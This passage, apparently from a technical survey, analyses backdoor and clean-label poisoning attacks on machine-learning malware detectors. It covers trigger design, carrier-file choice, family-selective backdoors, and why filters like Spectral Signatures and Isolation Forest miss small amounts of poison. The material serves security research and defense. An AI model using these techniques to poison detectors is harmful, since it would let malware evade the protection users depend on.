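Lowering the cut-off would not help much either, because any rule that removes files for having the Combined trigger's values also removes the hundreds or thousands of real programs that share them.

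The unrestricted attacks on the neural network also suggest that poison with the Combined trigger blends in well. Adding that trigger to benign files changed a clean network's accuracy on them by only about 0.3 percentage points. With independently chosen triggers, the clean network often classified almost none of the benign files as benign, so a defender with a trustworthy older network could have found the poison by looking for files whose labels differed from that network's predictions.

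### Better accuracy without better detection

Some of the accuracy figures are hard to reconcile with the removal counts. On the neural network, Spectral Signatures caught 15.1% of the Combined poison, exactly the share expected from removing samples at random, yet accuracy on triggered malware rose from 84.57% to 96.89%. With the rare-value trigger, recall was the same and accuracy rose from 40.99% to 64.08%. HDBSCAN removed more than half of the rare-value poison, yet accuracy fell to 35.08%.

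The loss of 900 poisoned files probably doesn't explain these gains. In the unrestricted tests on the network, halving the number of poisoned files from 6,000 to 3,000 barely changed accuracy under a 16-feature Combined trigger, from 11.09% to 11.66%.

Losing 45,000 benign files could matter more. A classifier trained on fewer benign files, with the most unusual ones missing, may label more files malicious. It would then catch more triggered malware but also flag more benign files. Severi and colleagues don't report clean accuracy or false positives after filtering, so their results can't confirm this. Random variation between training runs is another possible explanation, and they report no measure of spread for the mitigation results.

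These rows therefore aren't evidence that Spectral Signatures found the backdoor. A control that removes samples at random, repeated over several training runs, would help test the alternative explanation.

### What the 32 features assume

Isolation Forest's perfect recall depends on using a small set of features. When Severi and colleagues ran it on the full EMBER vector, it found only about 1% of the poisoned files. This is a little surprising, because *Isolation Forest* (2008), the paper that introduced the method, reports good results on data with many irrelevant attributes.

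The filter seems to have failed because its random splits rarely use the trigger's features. Only 17 of the 2,351 features carry the trigger, so a random split uses one of them about 0.7% of the time. Over ten splits, the chance of using at least one is about 7%. In most trees, a poisoned file is therefore no easier to isolate than the ordinary program it was made from. If the filter split only on the defender's 32 features, and these included all 17, more than half of the splits would use one.

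Recall on the full feature sets was 0% for Drebin, which has more than 545,000 features, and 12.5% for Contagio, which has 135. Both triggers had 30 features, so recall was higher where the trigger made up a larger share of the vector. But the attacks on these two datasets used the Combined strategy, which may account for some of the misses. Severi and colleagues also don't report how many clean files the full-feature filter removed, so none of the three figures can be compared with chance.

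The rise from 1% to 100% therefore depends on the defender's assumption that the attacker would target the most influential features. The filter would largely miss a trigger built mostly from features outside the list, though such a trigger would probably be weaker.

The defender also has to decide how long the list should be. Severi and colleagues report results only for 32 features and for the full vector, so it is unclear how quickly recall falls as the list grows. The defender couldn't find the best length by measuring recall on its own data, because it wouldn't know which files were poisoned.

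## How few poisoned samples are enough, and why do filters miss small numbers?

Thirty poisoned files in a training set of 600,000 can be enough to plant a broad backdoor in a neural network. Boosted trees and networks that read raw bytes have been more resistant, though they were tested with different triggers. Filters tend to do worse as the number of poisoned files falls, largely because a small group barely changes the statistics the filters compute.

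### Attack success at different rates

Severi and colleagues poisoned between 1,500 and 12,000 files, or 0.25% to 2% of the whole training set. When the attacker could change any feature, an eight-feature version of the neutral-value trigger got 69% of malware past LightGBM with 1,500 poisoned files, 90% with 3,000 and 97% with 6,000. A 16-feature trigger got 97.5% past with 1,500 files, so doubling the trigger's size helped about as much as quadrupling the number of poisoned files.

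On their neural network, adding more poisoned files sometimes weakened the attack. The 16-feature trigger succeeded 79% of the time with 3,000 poisoned files, 63% with 6,000 and 46% with 12,000. These are averages over five runs, and the rare-value trigger followed the same pattern, so the decline is probably not just noise.

The poisoning rate an attacker needs also depends on how well they can imitate the target classifier. Yang and colleagues used their own neural network to design triggers that each protect one Android malware family. They then used these triggers to poison a SecSVM, a linear classifier that spreads its weights evenly over many features so that no small set of them decides the result. The table gives the attack success rate for the protected family, with the rate for all other malware in parentheses. The poisoning rates are shares of the whole training set and correspond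 to roughly 100, 500 and 5,000 apps.

| Protected family | 0.1% poisoned | 0.5% poisoned | 5% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobisec | 0.306 (0.070) | 0.857 (0.322) | 0.980 (0.708) |
| Leadbolt | 0.613 (0.056) | 0.833 (0.238) | 0.950 (0.617) |
| Tencentprotect | 0.128 (0.243) | 0.322 (0.387) | 0.879 (0.715) |

When the target was another neural network, a 0.1% poisoning rate was enough for success rates of 0.900 to 0.985 on the same three families, even though the attacker's own network was much smaller. Against SecSVM, the attacker could make up for the mismatch between its model and the target by adding more poison, but the backdoor then stopped being selective, and at 5% it let through 62–72% of the malware that should still have been detected. When Tencentprotect was the protected family, the backdoor let through a larger share of other malware than of Tencentprotect at both lower rates.

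One drawback of SecSVM as a defense is that it performs worse than the neural network on ordinary files. Without any poison, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.837, compared with more than 0.92 for the neural network.

### Thirty files in 600,000

*Sparsity Brings Vulnerabilities* (Tian, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) planted broad backdoors with far less poison. The attack relies on many EMBER features having a huge range of possible values, of which nearly all real programs use only a small part. The rest of the range is almost empty, so hardly any ordinary files counteract a trigger placed there.

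The choice of files to carry the trigger also matters. The network can correctly classify a file that already looks benign without using the trigger, so it learns little about the trigger from that file. When a file looks unlike other benign software, the trigger becomes the easiest feature to use to classify it correctly. Tian and colleagues therefore chose files from the least typical 1% of the benign class.

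They trained a network like that of Severi and colleagues on the same EMBER data and poisoned 30, 150 or 300 files, which is 0.01%, 0.05% or 0.1% of the benign class and half those percentages of the whole training set. The table shows the attack success rate with 30 poisoned files and 16-feature triggers, averaged over five runs. The last row gives the result for their own trigger.

| Trigger | No poison | 30 benign files that resemble malware | 30 atypical benign files |
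|---|---|---|---|
| Combined | 80.8% | 71.3% | 78.3% |
| Neutral-value | 0% | 51.5% | 94.1% |
| Rare-value | 0% | 57.5% | 96.7% |
| Sparse-region | 0% | 99.97% | 99.99% |

With the neutral-value trigger, changing only the carrier files raised success from 51.5% to 94.1%. A clean network already misclassifies most files with the Combined trigger, and adding 30 poisoned files doesn't raise that rate. It took 300 atypical files to bring the success rate to 91%. Many real programs share this trigger's values, which hides it from filters but also seems to dilute the effect of a small amount of poison.

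The Android results depend more on the size of the trigger, because each feature can only be present or absent. Tian and colleagues used 220,000 recent apps for training, 120,000 of them benign. Ten poisoned apps, about 0.01% of the benign class, gave a success rate of 47% with a four-feature trigger and 99.5% with a 32-feature one. With the smaller trigger, the attacker needed 1,000 poisoned apps to reach 99%.

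Tian and colleagues also tried every number of poisoned files from one to 10,000. On the Windows network, a single poisoned file let all the triggered malware through. Adding more files strengthened the attack only if they were atypical, and large numbers of typical files weakened it. This could explain why more poison weakened Severi and colleagues' attack on the neural network, since they chose their carrier files at random.

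The scaling of the features may partly explain why one poisoned file in 600,000 can be enough. The network's inputs are scaled to have a mean of zero and a variance of one, so a value far outside the usual range becomes a very large number. One such input can change the network's weights a lot in training and dominate its output later. Tian and colleagues don't test this explanation.

The result does not hold for boosted trees. Poison designed on a neural network was relatively ineffective against LightGBM with 300 to 6,000 files, and the sparse-region trigger lost its advantage. Training selects a tree's splits by how much they improve the fit over the training data, so a split that helps only a few dozen files will rarely be the best one available.

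### Two networks that barely learned the trigger

In the same year, D'Onghia, Di Cesare and colleagues got nearly the opposite result in *Lookin' Out My Backdoor! Investigating Backdooring Attacks Against DL-driven Malware Detectors*. They attacked MalConv and AvastNet, two convolutional networks that read a program's raw bytes and learn their own features. Both networks had already learned from 500,000 files. The researchers introduced the poison in a later update with about 32,000 malicious and 32,000 benign files.

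The trigger was a fixed random string of 175 or 2,000 bytes at the end of a benign program. When the poisoned samples had correct labels, MalConv never missed more than 8.5% of triggered malware, even at poisoning rates of 30% or more, and it missed 4% of the same files after an update without poison. AvastNet missed 39.4% with the longer string at a 5% poisoning rate. At higher rates it missed between about 12% and 34%, so more poison didn't help the attack on either model.

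The networks could learn a byte string. When the attacker could put the trigger in malware and label it benign, at a 30% poisoning rate, 90% of triggered malware got past AvastNet and 91% got past MalConv. With correct labels, a network gains little from learning the string, because the rest of the file already indicates the label. D'Onghia and colleagues also suspect that the pooling layers, which keep only the strongest signals from each part of a file, discard the string before it reaches the classifier.

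They then designed a trigger from MalConv's internal features, using different bytes in each file to produce the same internal values. With full knowledge of the network, the attacker needed 32 poisoned files to get all 4,000 test samples past it. Without access to the network's weights, an attacker who knew a fifth of the original training data reached a success rate of at most 38%, at a 3% poisoning rate, and one who knew none of the data reached at most 32%, at a 9% poisoning rate.

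These percentages are hard to convert into file counts. The paper equates 32 files with 0.1% of a 32,000-file dataset, although its update set has about 64,000 files. It also equates 3% with 15,000 files, which would be correct only for the original 500,000 files.

The two studies contradict each other less than they seem to. Tian and colleagues put extreme values directly into a network's inputs, while a random string has to survive several layers first. Both studies found that the most effective carriers are benign files the classifier doesn't already recognize as benign. D'Onghia and colleagues' best attack used benign files that the current detector wrongly flags, and the attack needed slightly more poison without those files. A low poisoning rate therefore doesn't make an attack feasible unless the attacker also has a trigger that the particular model responds to.

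### Eight defenses against 30 and 100 poisoned files

Tian and colleagues tested eight defenses on a more realistic version of their attack, in which the attacker could set only 16 features and had to choose carrier files from separate data. They poisoned 30 Windows files or 100 Android apps. Six of the defenses produce a new classifier:

| Defense | Windows: triggered malware detected | Windows: clean accuracy | Android: triggered malware detected | Android: clean accuracy |
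|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.018% | 99.29% | 0.045% | 98.29% |
| Isolation Forest | 0.016% | 99.28% | 0.052% | 98.26% |
| Activation Clustering | 0.008% | 98.86% | 0.038% | 98.29% |
| Autoencoder | 2.24% | 97.96% | 44.63% | 96.75% |
| DP-SGD | 96.29–100% | 85.73–86.05% | 94.31–97.20% | 91.11–92.03% |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | 0.018% | 99.10% | 0.84% | 97.88% |
| Adversarial training | 0.011% | 98.71% | 0.050% | 97.92% |

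DP-SGD, a training method that limits each file's influence and adds random noise, was the only defense that stopped the attack on both datasets. It also raised the error rate on ordinary Windows files from 0.7% to about 14%. Tian and colleagues don't report how many of these errors were false alarms. If most were, the classifier may have caught triggered malware partly by flagging far more files of every kind.

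The autoencoder compresses each file's vector to 64 numbers and rebuilds it, which tends to smooth away unusual values. On Android, its detection rate ranged from 29% to 92% depending on the trigger. Pruning, which removes units that react strongly to small changes in their weights, did not help, and neither did adversarial training, which adds deliberately altered samples to the training data.

The other two defenses look for signs of a backdoor in the finished model. Neural Cleanse produced a 37-feature trigger for Windows and a four-feature one for Android, and neither included any of the 16 real features. MNTD separated backdoored Windows models from clean ones with an AUC of 0.84, but only 0.51 without its query-tuning step. On Android it scored 0.53 with tuning. It probably did worse on Android because the defender has to guess which features the trigger uses when building shadow models,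 and Android had more than 900 candidates, compared with only 35 editable features on Windows.

With only 30 poisoned files, a single test can show that a filter isn't excellent, but it can't show that the filter is worse than chance. Isolation Forest found none of the 30 poisoned Windows files, but it removed only 2.3% of the benign class, and random removal at that rate would also find none about half the time. Activation Clustering found two while removing 13% of the class. Random removal at that rate would find about four on average, and two or fewer in nearly a quarter of draws.

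These tests also don't show that the small number of poisoned samples caused the failure. Tian and colleagues ran Isolation Forest with default settings and don't mention reducing the features first. On the full EMBER vector, the same filter found only about 1% of the poison even when Severi and colleagues tested it with thousands of poisoned files. The sparse-region trigger should be conspicuous on the right features, since one version gave files a creation date in 2049 and 7,137 web addresses.

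### Why a smaller group is harder to find

Tran and colleagues proved that Spectral Signatures can separate poisoned samples from clean ones if Δ² ≥ 6σ²/ε, where Δ is the distance between the clean and poisoned averages and ε is the poisoned share. If ε falls by a factor of ten, the distance needed for this guarantee grows by a factor of √10, or about 3.2.

| Poisoned files among about 300,000 benign ones | Share of the class (ε) | Distance that guarantees separation |
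|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 2% | 17σ |
| 600 | 0.2% | 55σ |
| 30 | 0.01% | 245σ |

An attacker can use fewer files without changing the trigger, so Δ in the raw features stays about the same while the requirement rises.

Part of the requirement comes from the filter's cut-off. If a share ε of the files is poisoned, fewer than a share ε of the clean files can exceed the cut-off, or the filter may remove more clean files than poisoned ones. Chebyshev's inequality guarantees that at most σ²/t² of the clean files lie more than t from their average in any direction, so the cut-off t must be at least σ/√ε to guarantee this. That is about 7σ for a 2% share and 100σ for 0.01%. The poisoned files must then lie some distance beyond the cut-off.

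Chebyshev's inequality covers the worst case. If the clean files followed a bell curve, only one in 10,000 would lie more than 3.9σ from the mean, and a filter could succeed at much smaller distances. But Tian and colleagues found that most EMBER features follow something close to a power law, with a few files far out in the tail, so assuming a bell curve would be much too optimistic.

The filter also has to find the right direction, which is easier when the poison adds more variance. Poison 20σ from the clean data adds a variance of ε(1 − ε)Δ², which is 7.8σ² with 6,000 poisoned files, 0.8σ² with 600 and 0.04σ² with 30. Ordinary differences between programs can contribute as much as σ² in any direction. The variance from 6,000 files is well above that, but the variance from 30 is so small that the filter will probably pick a direction of ordinary variation instead.

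HDBSCAN can't form clusters smaller than a set minimum, which Severi and colleagues chose to be 3,000 files. An attack that uses 600 poisoned files, or 0.1% of the whole training set, therefore can't produce its own cluster. The algorithm must either treat those files as noise or include them in a cluster with at least 2,400 others, where a cluster-based removal rule can't single them out. The defender could lower the minimum to 600, but many groups of legitimate programs would then also qualify as clusters. The right minimum also depends on the number of poisoned files, which the defender doesn't know.

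Isolation Forest has no such limit, but when there is less poison, fewer of its small samples contain any. If each tree uses 256 files, about 99% of trees include at least one poisoned file when there are 6,000 of them, about 40% when there are 600, and 2.5% when there are 30. The remaining trees can't separate a poisoned file from the most extreme clean file in their sample, so both get the same score. The poisoned file may still look unusual, but less distinctly. This follows from how the algorithm works, and a test on a short list of features with 600, 100 and 30 poisoned files would show how much it matters.

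### Filling in the empty regions

Tian and colleagues propose removing the sparse regions before training. For each EMBER feature, their method takes the range that contains the middle half of the values, extends it by three times its width on each side, and moves anything outside to the nearest limit. It then divides features that still have a huge number of values into 100 equal segments, and merges any segment that holds less than a chosen share of the files into the neighboring segment with the more similar mix of malicious and benign files.

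With that share set at 8%, the network's clean accuracy was 99.18%, and its false positive rate rose from 0.48% to 0.74%. Small amounts of poison no longer worked, even though the attacker knew about the compression and prepared the poison on compressed data. The network still detected 41% of triggered malware after training with 2,000 poisoned files, whereas before compression it detected almost none with just 30.

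Some of this gain may be luck. A threshold of 16% gave worse protection than 8%, which is odd if compression alone is responsible. Tian and colleagues traced the difference to the carrier files, which the attacker chose from separate data. At 8%, these files happened to be less unusual compared with the defender's own data.

Other defenses also improved with compression, but the attack used 2,000 files instead of 30, which may explain part of the improvement. Neural Cleanse recovered six of the 16 trigger features, along with three wrong ones. The defender put these nine features into 6,000 malicious files and briefly retrained the network on 60,000 trusted samples. The retrained network detected 97.4% of triggered malware, with a clean accuracy of 98.7%. The same retraining without the recovered features did not remove the backdoor.

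The filters still performed poorly. Isolation Forest caught 1,862 of the 2,000 poisoned files (93%) but also discarded 69% of the clean benign files. Activation Clustering caught six, while removing as many files at random as it did would have caught about 99.

Android features have only two values, so compressing them means dropping rare ones. Tian and colleagues kept the 968 features that appeared in at least 1% of training apps. Clean accuracy barely changed, but 300 poisoned apps still let about 96% of triggered malware evade detection. Isolation Forest caught 53 of the 300, about four times as many as expected by chance, while removing 4.4% of the clean apps. Detection of triggered malware still rose only to 14%.

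### Does the share matter, or the number?

The malware experiments can't show whether the number of poisoned files or their share of the training set matters more, because each study used a training set of one size and changed only the amount of poison. Answering that would require repeating an attack with the same number of poisoned files on training sets of different sizes. About 30 poisoned files were enough for Tian and colleagues in a set of 600,000 and for D'Onghia and colleagues in an update of 64,000 or fewer, which hints that the number matters more. But the models and triggers were so different that the match could easily be a coincidence.

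The share of poison among the training files that resemble the triggered malware may be a more useful measure. When there are almost no such files, one poisoned file can be the only example the network has. With the Combined trigger, hundreds or thousands of real programs resemble the triggered malware, and 30 poisoned files had no visible effect. This would explain why neither the total number nor the overall share of poisoned files predicts an attack's success very well.

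*Weaponizing Ground Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) fits this idea, though it studies a different kind of poisoning. The attack alters copies of a chosen program just enough to change antivirus products' verdicts, so the copies enter the training data with the wrong label. It is neither clean-label poisoning nor a backdoor, because it has no trigger and affects only the chosen programs. The study targeted 60 programs and tested eight detectors. With labels from 13 antivirus products, five altered copies per program, or 0.004% of the training set, made the detectors misclassify 56% of the targets on average. A hundred copies, or 0.06%, raised this to 92%.

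They then applied six defenses to the 100-copy attack, five of which removed the most suspicious 5% of each class. The poison for all 60 programs made up 3.7% of the training set, so a 5% cut was large enough to remove most of it. The attack still succeeded 82–87% of the time. Yang, Wang and colleagues don't report how much of the poison each filter removed, but 25 copies per program also achieved 82% without any defense. The best filter may therefore have removed about three-quarters of the poison and still left enough for the attack to work.

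If the number of poisoned files an attacker needs stays constant as training sets grow, larger sets favor the attacker. Thirty poisoned files in a set of 60 million, half of it benign, would be one in a million benign files. The distance that guarantees spectral separation would be ten times greater than with 30 poisoned files in a set of 600,000, and a filter that removed 2% of the benign class would discard about 600,000 clean files to catch at most 30 poisoned ones.

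## How does a backdoor for a single malware family work?

Yang and colleagues call their family-selective attack Jigsaw Puzzle because the family's shared traits and the trigger must fit together, like two puzzle pieces, to produce the wrong label.

In the main tests on Android apps, the backdoor let through 74–98% of the chosen family. It also let through 9–66% of all other malware carrying the trigger, so it was only partly selective.

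### Three conditions on one trigger

Let T be the malware family that the attacker wants to protect, R the remaining malware and B the benign files. G is again the poisoned classifier, and x′ is a file's vector with the trigger in it. The attacker wants:

- G(x′) = benign for files in T
- G(x′) = malicious for files in R
- G(x′) = benign for files in B

As with any backdoor, files without the trigger should be unaffected.

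The second condition makes the backdoor selective. Violating it doesn't directly harm the attacker, since other malware authors don't know the trigger, but it makes the backdoor easier to find.

To find a trigger, the attacker trains a stand-in for the target classifier and searches for a small set of features that comes close to meeting all three conditions. The conditions can conflict, so a search that puts more weight on protecting the family may also protect other malware.

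### Why all the poison is benign

Because the setting is clean-label, the attacker puts the trigger into randomly chosen benign apps and submits only those. If the attacker submitted malware from the protected family with the trigger in it, antivirus products would presumably label it malicious, and training on it would work against the backdoor. Yang and colleagues also expect benign submissions to attract less suspicion.

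The training data therefore contain no examples of the protected malware with the trigger. Training can only teach the model to associate the trigger with benign files, so the attacker can make the backdoor selective only through the choice of trigger.

A backdoor could work for a single family in two ways, shown here with invented numbers. Suppose a simple classifier adds up points for each feature and flags any file that scores above zero. Apps in the chosen family score 3, other malware scores 8, and poisoning makes the trigger worth −5. With the trigger, the family's apps score −2 and pass, while other malware scores 3 and is still flagged. The trigger lowers every file's score by the same amount, and only this family passes because it already scored close to zero. A neural network can also respond to combinations of features, so the trigger might be worth −5 alongside the family's traits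 but only −1 elsewhere. This second mechanism is closer to the jigsaw idea.

Yang and colleagues don't separate the two, but one of their tests suggests that the first can be enough. They designed triggers on a neural network and used them to poison a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that in its linear form only adds up weighted features. With 0.1% of the whole training set poisoned, the SVM let through 92% of the Mobisec family and only 8% of other malware. With the same attack, it let through 20% of the Leadbolt family, which Yang and colleagues found was further from the SVM's decision boundary.

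Raising the poisoning rate to 0.5% increased the backdoor's success rate to 100% for Mobisec and 76% for Leadbolt, but 54% and 46% of other malware, respectively, also got through. This would be expected with the simple classifier, because a stronger trigger moves every file further towards benign. The backdoor lost selectivity in a similar way with SecSVM, the more robust linear classifier discussed earlier.

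### Results for ten families

The main experiment used 149,534 Android apps, of which 14,775 were malware from 400 families. Yang and colleagues randomly assigned two-thirds of the apps to training and the rest to testing. They represented each app by the presence or absence of 10,000 features and trained a neural network with one hidden layer of 1,024 units. The poison was about 100 benign apps, or 0.1% of the training set.

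Yang and colleagues chose ten families at random and built a separate backdoor for each. The table gives the attack success rate on the chosen family and the leakage, which is the success rate of the same trigger on all other malware. Both rates include only apps that a clean classifier detects without the trigger. The first pair of columns gives results for triggers added only to the feature vectors, and the second pair for triggers that an attacker could build into working apps.

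| Family | Apps | Success, vectors only | Leakage, vectors only | Success, buildable trigger | Leakage, buildable trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plankton | 34 | 97.7% | 18.3% | 88.2% | 3.6% |
| Mobisec | 48 | 97.9% | 23.4% | 92.5% | 13.3% |
| Adwo | 60 | 81.0% | 28.2% | 97.0% | 90.8% |
| Youmi | 65 | 80.0% | 47.6% | 92.6% | 87.5% |
| Cussul | 117 | 91.6% | 66.3% | 88.9% | 62.8% |
| Tencentprotect | 142 | 95.4% | 50.0% | 92.0% | 41.8% |
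| Anydown | 188 | 95.9% | 14.0% | 69.3% | 28.5% |
| Leadbolt | 210 | 92.7% | 8.7% | 79.1% | 4.1% |
| Airpush | 1,021 | 74.2% | 12.3% | 100% | 99.2% |
| Kuguo | 2,845 | 96.8% | 41.2% | 99.8% | 91.9% |

The vector-only figures are averages over five training runs with the same trigger. They are still rough for the smallest families, because one Plankton app accounts for at least three percentage points in any single run. The other two goals were easier to meet. The poisoned classifiers wrongly flagged at most 0.09% of benign apps with the trigger, and their F1 scores on ordinary apps stayed between 0.912 and 0.928, compared with 0.926 for a clean classifier.

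The trigger is designed to work for only one family, but in tests it also activated the backdoor in some malware from other families. Even the Leadbolt backdoor, the most selective in the vector-only tests, let through about one in eleven other malicious apps. Yang and colleagues consider leakage of 50–60% acceptable for the attacker because the defenses they tried still missed such backdoors. *PBP* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2024), a paper on repairing backdoored malware classifiers, describes the design but not these results when it says the trigger cannot activate the backdoor in other families.

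The reported results don't include how often these triggers fool a classifier trained without poison, so some of the success may be ordinary evasion. Poisoning clearly caused much of the success in the SVM tests, where the same Leadbolt trigger's success rate rose from 20% to 76% with five times as much poison.

### What limits selectivity

Yang and colleagues attribute the leakage for Cussul and Tencentprotect to their resemblance to other malware. The features common in these two families are also common in other malware, perhaps because malware authors reuse each other's code, so a trigger that complements these families will complement other malware too. To check this, Yang and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to separate each of four families from the rest. The error was 0.0313 for Cussul and 0.0088 for Tencentprotect, but only 0.0006 for Mobisec and 0.0010 for Leadbolt. The order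 fits the explanation, but four families is a small sample, and the paper doesn't define the error measure.

Their other measure of similarity is less helpful. It compares the average distance between two apps in a family with the average distance from that family's apps to other malware. Each feature is either present or absent, so squaring a distance gives the number of features on which two apps differ. Two Mobisec apps typically differ on about 22 features, and a Mobisec app and one from another family differ on about 53. For Youmi the figures are about 63 and 67, so its apps are only slightly more similar to each other than to other malware.

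In all ten families, samples were closer to each other than to other malware, which supports the basic idea of the attack. But the size of this gap doesn't predict leakage, because a family can be very uniform and still have no traits of its own. Cussul has the most leakage, even though it is the most tightly grouped of the ten families relative to its distance from other malware.

The Airpush backdoor leaked little but protected only 74.2% of the family. The apps that were still detected usually had many features associated with malware, which a small trigger may not be enough to outweigh. When Yang and colleagues changed the balance between the conditions, the share of Airpush apps protected rose to 90.8%, but leakage rose from 12.3% to 42.3%.

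Results for the buildable triggers suggest that a larger trigger has a similar effect. Code that adds one feature to an app usually adds others too, which enlarged most of the triggers. The four triggers with at least 73 features leaked 87% or more, while the six with 66 or fewer leaked 63% or less. The Airpush trigger grew from 47 features to 80 and let through every app in the family, along with nearly all other malware.

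An attacker can reduce leakage by avoiding features with many side effects. This lowered leakage from 90.8% to 59.3% for Adwo and from 87.5% to 54.8% for Youmi, but the attack's success rate on Youmi also fell from 92.6% to 73.2%.

Family size seems to matter less than these traits. Yang and colleagues also attacked the 13 largest families, which make up 80% of the malware, and judged the results reasonable for eight of them. The attack worked fairly well for Kuguo, the largest family. For Artemis, which has 1,057 apps, the success rate was 58.5% and leakage was 58.2%, so the backdoor wasn't selective. "Artemis" appears to be a generic name that antivirus software gives to suspicious files, so its apps may share no author or code for a trigger to complement.

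### When the defender already knows the family

A security company will often have older samples of the malware that an attacker wants to protect, but the main experiments apparently kept the chosen family out of the defender's training data, which favors the attacker. In a follow-up test, Yang and colleagues gave the defender about two-thirds of the family's samples without the trigger, correctly labelled as malicious.

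| Family | Success without the samples | Success with the samples | Leakage without the samples | Leakage with the samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobisec | 97.9% | 99.6% | 23.4% | 23.8% |
| Leadbolt | 92.7% | 88.1% | 8.7% | 34.3% |
| Tencentprotect | 95.4% | 88.5% | 50.0% | 52.2% |

The attack's success rate stayed above 88%, probably because the samples don't carry the trigger. They only strengthen the link between the family's traits and the label "malicious". Leadbolt's leakage changed the most, roughly quadrupling. The samples may not account for the whole difference between the two tests, because the trigger sizes also differ, which suggests that the attacker computed new triggers.

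The backdoor also worked on later versions of the malware. Yang and colleagues poisoned a classifier using data from 2015 and 2016, then tested apps from 2017 to 2020 in eight of the ten families. Among apps that the classifier still detected without the trigger, the backdoor's success rate ranged from 47.8% for Adwo to 89.3% for Airpush. Many other apps evaded the classifier even without the trigger. For example, it detected only 62 of 223 usable Plankton apps. Yang and colleagues didn't retrain the classifier, so the test doesn't show whether the backdoor would survive regular retraining.

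### More leakage on Windows

Yang and colleagues repeated the attack on BODMAS, which contains 57,293 malicious and 77,142 benign Windows files from 2019 and 2020. They again chose ten families at random and kept most settings the same. The poisoning rate seems to have stayed at 0.1%, which would be about 90 files. The classifier was a neural network with three hidden layers.

Success on the chosen families ranged from 77.4% to 100%, but leakage ranged from 30.5% to 96.6%. Median leakage was 72%, compared with 26% for the ten Android families. Yang and colleagues suggest that Windows features can take many values, which makes the search larger and a selective trigger harder to find.

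Four of the Windows backdoors were barely selective. For those, they ran the search again with a stronger preference for small triggers:

| Family | Features in first trigger | Success | Leakage | Features in smaller trigger | Success | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zegost | 147 | 100% | 95.1% | 70 | 87.0% | 55.6% |
| Mocrt | 243 | 100% | 93.0% | 38 | 95.3% | 27.0% |
| Mydoom | 281 | 95.8% | 83.1% | 11 | 84.0% | 40.2% |
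| Padodor | 381 | 100% | 96.6% | 69 | 92.4% | 64.1% |

The trigger for Mydoom, which has 299 files in the collection, shrank by the largest proportion, from 281 features to 11. All four backdoors became more selective but somewhat less successful. With these replacements, median leakage across the ten families fell to 52%, still twice the Android figure.

These tests changed only feature vectors, and the attacker could choose from all 2,381 features. Severi and colleagues could independently set only 17 features in a working Windows program, so an attacker probably couldn't build most of these triggers. A selective trigger might be harder to find with so few features, but these tests didn't examine that.

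### Subpopulation poisoning

Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020), in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, studied a related way to target one group and leave the rest alone. Their attack has no trigger. The attacker adds training samples that resemble the group but carry the wrong label, so the classifier makes mistakes on the group's ordinary, unmodified members. They measure two effects:

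target damage = increase in the error rate within the group

collateral damage = increase in the error rate outside the group

One test on small photographs divided the images into 100 groups and added about as many mislabelled images as the attacked group contained. Target damage averaged 61.6 percentage points for the five worst-affected groups, while collateral damage averaged 1.3 points. Leakage in Jigsaw Puzzle is a kind of collateral damage that affects only malware carrying the trigger.

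Jagielski and colleagues also prove that some classifiers can't be defended against this attack. The proof assumes that the data consist of k non-overlapping groups and that the learning algorithm can identify each sample's group. The algorithm gives each group a single label, malicious or benign in this setting, choosing the label that produces the fewest errors on that group's training samples alone.

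The attacker then copies every training sample in the smallest group and reverses the labels. The group now has equal evidence for both labels, and nothing in the data shows which half is genuine. An attacker who wanted to be sure of breaking the tie would add one more sample. If the training set has n samples, the smallest of k groups has at most n/k, so the attack needs at most about n/k poisoned samples. For a malware family with five files, that means five or six.

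Malware families don't meet these conditions well. They overlap, as Cussul shows, and a detector receives a feature vector without a family name. A neural network also uses the same weights for every family, so samples from one group affect the labels it assigns to others. Jigsaw Puzzle depends on this effect, because its poison consists of benign apps from outside the protected family. Under the theorem's assumptions, those apps would have no effect on that family.

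The attacker in the proof also needs false labels, which a clean-label attacker doesn't have. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* comes closer to the proof's setting because its attack gets altered malware into the training data with the wrong label. The theorem therefore doesn't show that family-selective backdoors are impossible to detect.

In experiments on real data, Jagielski and colleagues found that defenses could detect more of the poison than the theorem allows. On photographs of faces, Activation Clustering caught all the poison while removing 25.7% of the training set, a recall about four times the chance level, but target damage fell only from 22.2 to 18.8 points. Spectral Signatures caught 45% of the poison while removing 15% of the data, yet target damage rose to 29.0 points. On film reviews, Activation Clustering caught 44.7% of the poison while removing 31.1% of the data, and Spectral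 Signatures caught 13.3% while removing 15%.

Some groups are also easier to attack than others. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) reports that susceptibility varies widely between groups in census data, even with stronger attacks. Yang and colleagues found similar variation among malware families.

Jagielski and colleagues suggest working around their theorem by checking the classifier against a carefully labelled validation set that covers the groups an attacker might choose. This check could reveal subpopulation poisoning, because the classifier would misjudge ordinary members of the group. It would probably miss a family-selective backdoor, because the classifier still detects the family's files as malicious until the attacker adds the trigger.

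## What do defenses detect when the backdoor protects one family?

None of the four defenses that Yang and colleagues tested reliably detected Jigsaw Puzzle, a backdoor that protects one malware family, and most results were close to guessing. Two of them, STRIP and MNTD, did detect a broad backdoor in the same kind of Android classifier. This comparison can't show whether protecting only one family made the backdoor harder to detect, because the classifiers with the selective backdoor were also trained on very little poisoned data, and the defender prepared MNTD differently for them.

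Yang and colleagues found no defense designed for malware classifiers, so they used general ones, developed mostly for images. To check that these could work on Android data, they built a broad backdoor as a baseline. Its trigger is the 10 to 20 features that a linear classifier most strongly associates with benign apps, and the backdoored classifier labeled 99.98% of malware carrying the trigger as benign. They don't report how many apps they poisoned to achieve this. They tested STRIP and MNTD on the baseline but report no baseline results for Neural Cleanse or Activation Clustering.

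### STRIP

STRIP mixes an app with clean apps and flags it if the predictions for the mixtures are unusually uniform. This depends on the trigger deciding the label of almost anything that contains it. A selective trigger breaks this assumption because it should have little effect without the protected family's traits.

Yang and colleagues ran STRIP on 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered apps, five times for each backdoor. The table shows the share of triggered apps caught when the defender accepts false alarms on 3% or 15% of clean apps. Flagging apps at random would catch 3% and 15% of the triggered apps, respectively.

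| Backdoor | AUC | Caught at 3% false alarms | Caught at 15% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad baseline | 0.801 | 3.0% | 66.5% |
| Mobisec only | 0.486 | 3.0% | 11.7% |
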